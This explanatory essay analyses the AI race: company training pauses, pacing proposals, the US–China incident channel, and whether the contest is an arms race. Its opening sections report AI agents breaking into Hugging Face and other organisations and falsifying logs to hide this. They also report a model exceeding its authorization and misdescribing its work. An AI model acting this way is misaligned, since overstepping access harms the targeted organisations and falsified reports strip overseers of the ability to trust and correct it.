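Within six months, OpenAI and Anthropic had both stopped some of their work. In July, during a cybersecurity evaluation, nearly 700 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. They also falsified logs to try to hide their activity, according to a Reuters report cited in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. That same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests.

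| Company | What it stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Training to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks, announced on 18 August |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic | Some higher-risk training | Several weeks, announced on 31 August |
| OpenAI | Other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models | From late September; training resumed by mid-November |
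| OpenAI | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Cancelled in late September |

OpenAI resumed training its most capable models only after cutting off their internet access, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

The pauses count against the strongest version of the claim, that competition prevents any company from stopping while others continue. But they followed accidents, so they show how the companies reacted to failure, not how careful they had been beforehand. No one has shown that competition caused the weak security that let the agents out, only that the race came before the break-ins. Most public information about the length and scope of the pauses comes from the companies themselves.

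GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of a company giving up a launch. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* that the model failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty. OpenAI said the model had fallen short at "staying within scope and authorization" and at telling users what work it had done. Customers don't want an agent that exceeds its permissions and misdescribes its work, so OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold the model back. The Oxford model rules out cases like this, in which safety and sales favor the same decision.

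The delay lasted about seven weeks. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, days before Anthropic's shares began trading. It was the first public model that OpenAI rated "high" for its ability to speed up AI development, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), and OpenAI extended its monitoring and tightened its filters. Bloomberg reports that the two dates were close but gives no evidence that OpenAI rushed its tests to meet either one.

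### Proposals to slow down together

People who want a slower race often call for "pacing", as in the title of the open letter "Pacing the Frontier". On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposing that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate how fast it moves, and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed unilaterally to bringing in the evaluators.

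Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Elon Musk, whose company develops Grok, posted "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg disagreed, implying that the industry didn't need a general slowdown. He pointed out that Meta had already delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, so a company could make that decision for itself. President Trump rejected new guardrails, and the White House accord signed later that month covers audits and controls but doesn't address the speed of development.

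Evaluators could help with the lack of trust that Askell and colleagues identified, because a company could learn whether its rivals were keeping their promises without seeing their secrets. OpenAI's quick response also resembles what Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues predicted, that one firm's commitment changes what others do. But admitting evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice than delaying a model, and neither company promised to slow down alone. An agreement on pace would be harder to reach. Antitrust law is meant to stop competitors from colluding at their customers' expense, so the companies would probably want the government's approval first.

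### Would China slow down?

Opponents of a slowdown usually reply that China would keep going. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued in November that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that China was behind but close enough to believe it could catch up, according to VOA.

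Theory gives the objection some support. In Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's model (*Safety Not Guaranteed*, 2022), a hostile country that is only slightly behind may gamble on an unsafe technology to get ahead. But the leader can also use the objection to excuse almost any risk. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might tolerate a chance of 10 per cent or more of losing control of AI if they considered falling behind unacceptable. The paper does not claim that any official has yet made this choice.

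The objection also assumes that China's speed doesn't depend on America's. If Chinese developers rely on copying American models as much as Anthropic alleges, a slowdown at the leading American developers would slow China too, though probably by less.

Governments could also bargain. *The IAEA Solution* analyses a pact in which the country that is behind gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. American policy has moved in the opposite direction. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened limits on Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips, and China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the change.

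### The US–China dialogue

The Chinese and American governments have begun to talk about AI accidents. Their officials held a first dialogue on AI during trade negotiations in September 2026, China's commerce ministry said in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At their summit in Washington later that month, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold further talks in November. The US government, however, called the November round the first, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. The two sides also differed on the name. Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reports that Washington prefers "super intelligence" and that Beijing said only that it respected the American wording.

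A working channel would need rules about when to use it. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist, told VOA that one likely trigger was an AI agent breaking into computers in either country, as OpenAI's agents had done at Hugging Face. Each government would first have to require its companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected them to concentrate on serious harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

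On November 10, Bessent said both sides also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026). Sharing these methods can make both countries' models safer without revealing either side's progress to the other, so it avoids the danger Armstrong and colleagues found in such knowledge.

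Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to work together to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI. But he told Fox News that both leaders wanted regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, though he may have meant national rules.

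The next day Bessent announced that the leaders had agreed neither country should launch a major military operation without a person involved. This goes beyond Xi's 2024 agreement with President Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent did not explain how either country could check that the other was complying, and stressed that the agreement would not affect their competition for the lead in AI.

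The incident channel would not slow that competition either, because each country would still gain as much as before from being first. It could stop one country from mistaking an accident for an attack. As of 20 November, there was no public sign that the channel was operating or that the two sides had agreed on a threshold for using it. Trump and Xi plan to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

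## Is it really an arms race?

The AI race meets some of the criteria for an arms race, but none of its three contests clearly meets them all. Companies respond to one another and are spending at an extraordinary rate, mostly for commercial reasons. The United States and China also compete for military reasons, but AI has so far accounted for only a small share of American defence spending. The rivalry between the two states is better described as a "security dilemma", in which steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe.

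### The tests

The best-known definition of an arms race comes from the political scientist Michael Wallace. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021) applies his 1979 work to AI. Wallace defined an arms race as abnormal, simultaneous growth in the military spending of two or more countries, caused by their rivalry and not by domestic politics. The rivals also had to be roughly comparable in strength. He put normal growth at 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation, and arms-race growth at above 10 per cent, sometimes as high as 25. At 5 per cent a budget doubles in about 14 years, and at 20 per cent in less than four. Other scholars set different thresholds or none.

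An arms race requires identifiable rivals, a build-up by each in response to the other, abnormal growth and a military purpose. Britain and Germany met these conditions when they built battleships against each other before the First World War. Whether even the Cold War was an arms race is disputed. In *Understanding the Arms Race*, Gray (1982) agreed with the strategist Albert Wohlstetter that the term was as misleading as it was informative about the United States and the Soviet Union.

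### Company against company

The leading AI developers are rivals and respond to each other's launches and prices. Their spending also meets the growth criterion for an arms race. The four largest spenders roughly tripled their capital spending in two years, a growth rate of about 70 per cent a year.

The technology companies are mostly competing for customers. CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* points out that the leading companies aren't building weapons, and that revenue and market share are the most reliable measures of their success. In a paper on defence technology for Chatham House, a London policy institute, Bego (2026) finds that military sales are growing but are still too small to make up for the companies' enormous investments.

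### State against state

The United States and China are clearly rivals, and Scharre accepts that they may be comparable enough for Wallace's definition. The two countries also respond to each other, though not always by building more of the same thing. After Washington restricted chip exports, DeepSeek trained V3 and R1 on the H800, which Nvidia had designed for China to comply with the rules, as *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes. Export controls are meant to slow a rival down, whereas Britain answered German battleships by building more of its own. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* also cites the US decision to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions as a sign that Washington hasn't consistently behaved as if it were racing.

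The term "arms race" is hardest to justify on the basis of spending growth. Scharre used an estimate that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in fiscal 2020, about 0.7 per cent of its budget. In a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he put the share at roughly 1 per cent and called the rivalry an "adoption competition", in which the advantage goes to the military that learns to use AI best.

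The Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for AI and autonomous systems for fiscal 2026, but that includes drones and other hardware, so it isn't comparable with the figure for 2020. Wallace also measured whole military budgets, so the apparent growth of about 18 per cent a year, though well within his range for an arms race, doesn't show that there is one. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that in 2024 military spending grew by 5.7 per cent in the United States and 7.0 per cent in China after inflation. Both rates are between his two ranges. The answer could change soon, because in January 2026 President Trump called for a military budget of $1.5 trillion for fiscal 2027, up from about $1 trillion.

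AI has military uses. *The Great AI Game* (Späth, 2026) cites press reports that the Pentagon's Maven system, running partly on Claude, helped planners choose more than 1,000 targets in Iran within 24 hours in February 2026. It also has many civilian uses, so Scharre compares AI to electricity rather than a missile. He expects the civilian uses to matter more for national power in the long run, as civilian uses of technology did in the Industrial Revolution. Between 1830 and 1890, output per person more than doubled in Britain and Germany but rose by only 7 per cent in Russia.

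### Agency against agency

The NSA and China's Ministry of State Security are also rivals, but outsiders can't tell whether either bought a model because the other had. The published US intelligence budget grew by less than 3 per cent over two years, far below Wallace's threshold. The fiscal 2027 request would exceed that threshold if Congress approved all of it, though the share for AI is secret. China publishes no comparable figure.

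Spying also differs from a naval build-up. If the NSA translates more Chinese phone calls, Chinese officials gain little by translating more American ones, and would do better to hide their own. Scharre notes that biologists also speak of arms races, as when prey evolve better camouflage and predators get better at detecting it. The biological sense fits intelligence agencies better than Wallace's definition does, since a model like Mythos can be used for both attack and defence.

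| Contest | Identifiable rivals | Build-up in response | Abnormal growth | Military purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly no |
| United States and China | Yes | Partly | Not clearly by 2026 | Partly |
| Intelligence agencies | Yes | Unknown | Not in published US budgets | Partly |

### The case for the name

In September 2017 Vladimir Putin told Russian students that whoever led in AI would become the ruler of the world. He then said that he didn't want anyone to have a monopoly and that Russia would share its knowledge, but people who quote the remark often leave this out.

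The US National Security Commission on AI, created by Congress and chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, warned in 2021 that America was not prepared to defend itself or compete in the AI era. It called for much more spending on research and faster military adoption. It also devoted a chapter to the risks of autonomous weapons, as Scharre notes. Another congressional commission went further in 2024 and proposed a programme like the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), according to *Against racing to AGI* (2025).

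In July 2025, the White House made the language of racing official policy by calling its AI plan "Winning the Race". *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) collects similar statements from both parties. Defence secretary Pete Hegseth came closest to describing an arms race when he said that in military AI "speed wins", and that moving too slowly was riskier than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that doesn't reliably do what people intend. Most officials spoke only of a "race", but *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes a House Republican who told a hearing that the country was in "an arms race with China".

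Supporters of the name can reasonably reply to Scharre's figures that Wallace's test suits battleships, which governments pay for. But investors finance most AI, and a government can put a commercial model to military use within months, so much of the build-up could fall outside military budgets. Scharre anticipated part of this argument and answered that counting private money would make the total larger but weaken the case for calling it an "arms" race, since most of that money doesn't buy weapons.

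### The case against

Arbel and Tokson, both law professors, object to the word "race" as well. Unlike the space race to the Moon, AI competition has no finish line. A lead is also hard to keep because knowledge spreads. For example, OpenAI's o1 showed competitors that reasoning models worked, and DeepSeek soon had one of its own.

They accept that some leads last for decades, as with stealth aircraft and the machines that print advanced chips, because these technologies depend on factories and hard-won manufacturing skill. Their argument would weaken if AI began to improve itself quickly, since the leader might then pull further ahead. They expect shortages of hardware and electricity to limit that effect, but nobody has yet been able to test this.

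Talk of a race can do harm even if no race exists. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) distinguishes the risks of the rhetoric from those of an actual race, such as careless safety work and conflict between states. Leaders who think they are losing may cut short public debate, treat foreign researchers as enemies and start the race they fear.

Scharre thinks "security dilemma" is a more accurate term for this danger. If one army lets software choose targets in seconds, its opponent may feel forced to do the same, even if slower decisions would make both safer. He compares this to stock markets, where automated trading has caused sudden crashes. A regulator can halt trading, but no one has the authority to halt two armies. Trump and Xi's November 2026 agreement on human involvement in military operations addresses this danger.

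### Is China racing for AGI?

Ó hÉigeartaigh has since questioned whether the race has two sides. *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* argues that China's AI strategy puts long-term development first, while American companies pursue superintelligence. Xi told senior officials in April 2025 that AI should be strongly oriented towards applications, which supports this view. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a similar argument, that the race to AGI is mainly between companies based in the United States.

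But Chinese companies don't always share their government's priorities. DeepSeek's founder has called AGI his company's goal, and in February 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called it his company's main objective. China could also be in an arms race without seeking AGI, since an army can gain a great deal from software that only recognises targets or steers drones. Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument is therefore a strong objection to claims that Beijing is racing to build superintelligence, but it has little bearing on ordinary military competition.

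### Two contests or many

Späth, who wrote his analysis for the Austrian institute oiip in cooperation with Austria's defence ministry, describes two competitions between states. The United States and China compete for the lead, and he thinks the loser's disadvantage will grow over time. Other countries can't control every part of the supply chain, because the United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15 per cent and the European Union about 5. These countries compete instead to depend on others on better terms. They can get most of what they need, because downloadable models catch up with the best closed ones in three to six months.

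That last point weakens his account of the two leaders, because if followers need only a few months to catch up, coming second is not obviously a lasting loss for China or the United States either. Späth acknowledges that the pattern could end if developers found a way to prevent distillation.

Bego expects AI to have more than two centres of power, and governments to treat it increasingly as a security matter. Defence technology start-ups in the United States and Europe raised an estimated $7.7 billion in venture capital in the first ten months of 2025, more than twice the total for 2024. Governments also worry that foreign suppliers could cut them off. In early 2025 the Trump administration threatened Ukraine's access to the Starlink satellite network and briefly had another company withhold satellite images. In a March 2026 poll, 86 per cent of Europeans thought a sudden loss of American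 technology was plausible.

Bego's account supports both sides. More military investment and more distrust make "arms race" a better description than it was when Scharre wrote. But many of these countries are trying to depend less on an ally rather than match an enemy's arsenal. This fits neither Wallace's definition nor the idea of a single race. Bego calls her conclusions speculative.

### The missile gap

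Intelligence agencies can feed an arms race by overestimating a rival. In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile, and in October it launched Sputnik, the first satellite. A year after the test, US intelligence estimated that the Soviets could have 100 intercontinental missiles in 1960 and 500 by 1961 or 1962. American spy planes had photographed only part of the country, so analysts based their estimates on how many missiles Soviet factories could build rather than how many they had built. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, made the error worse by boasting about production. The US Air Force, which wanted more missiles and bombers, gave higher estimates than the Army and Navy.

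John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on closing this "missile gap". By September 1961, satellite photographs had helped lower the estimate to 10–25 launchers, and later accounts put the true number at about four. The United States was already ahead, but it still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles during the 1960s. In October 1961 the Pentagon publicly described America's superiority. Many historians think Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba the following year partly to reduce that advantage.

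An analyst could make the same mistake with AI by treating the chips a country could obtain, or the goals in its government's plan, as systems already in use. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends checking such assumptions by tracking chip smuggling and Chinese data centres' electricity use.

### How accurate are estimates of Chinese AI?

The US government doesn't appear to have published any intelligence estimate of Chinese AI that is detailed enough to check. In their public threat assessment of March 2025, US intelligence agencies said that China aimed to displace the United States as the most influential AI power by 2030, but that claim is about China's ambitions rather than its capabilities.

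Public forecasts have both overestimated and underestimated China's progress. In 2017 Schmidt predicted that China would catch up by 2020 and be ahead by 2025. The presidential candidate Andrew Yang warned in a 2019 debate that America might already be losing "the AI arms race", a claim that Foreign Policy (2019) disputed. China had not caught up by 2020, and *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* reports evidence that Western observers have tended to overestimate its progress. By 2024 Schmidt thought America was two or three years ahead. DeepSeek's R1 then came close to o1 within four months, so many observers who had once overestimated China were underestimating it.

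Since January 2025, outsiders have had better evidence because they can download and test many Chinese models, which Americans could not do with Soviet missiles. In September 2025 a US government testing centre reported that DeepSeek's models trailed leading American ones in performance and security. Such tests don't show how well the Chinese military uses the models, and they would become much harder if Beijing prevented the best ones from being released abroad. CEPA warns that AI strength can be measured in so many ways that people can support almost any story by choosing their measures carefully.

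### Who gains from the label?

AI companies have used fear of China to argue against rules they dislike. *Against racing to AGI* cites OpenAI's opposition to limits on training with copyrighted material. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, whose company Scale AI worked for the Pentagon, bought a newspaper advertisement telling Trump that America must win "the AI war". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* documents similar messages in industry papers and congressional hearings. It draws on research that its author did with Ó hÉigeartaigh, so it doesn't support the criticism independently of Ó hÉigeartaigh's work.

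Appeals to competition with China don't always persuade lawmakers. In 2025, industry groups used them to support a ten-year ban on state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the ban from a budget bill.

Military and intelligence officials can use the "arms race" label to seek larger budgets and faster purchasing, as the Air Force did with the missile gap. Chinese companies can benefit from the label too, because their government has its own reasons to support them. Bego cites an estimate that the state provided about $56 billion of the $98 billion invested in Chinese AI in 2025.

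Companies cite the same rivalry to support opposite policies. Anthropic argues for tighter chip controls, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues for selling chips to China so that developers there keep relying on American technology.
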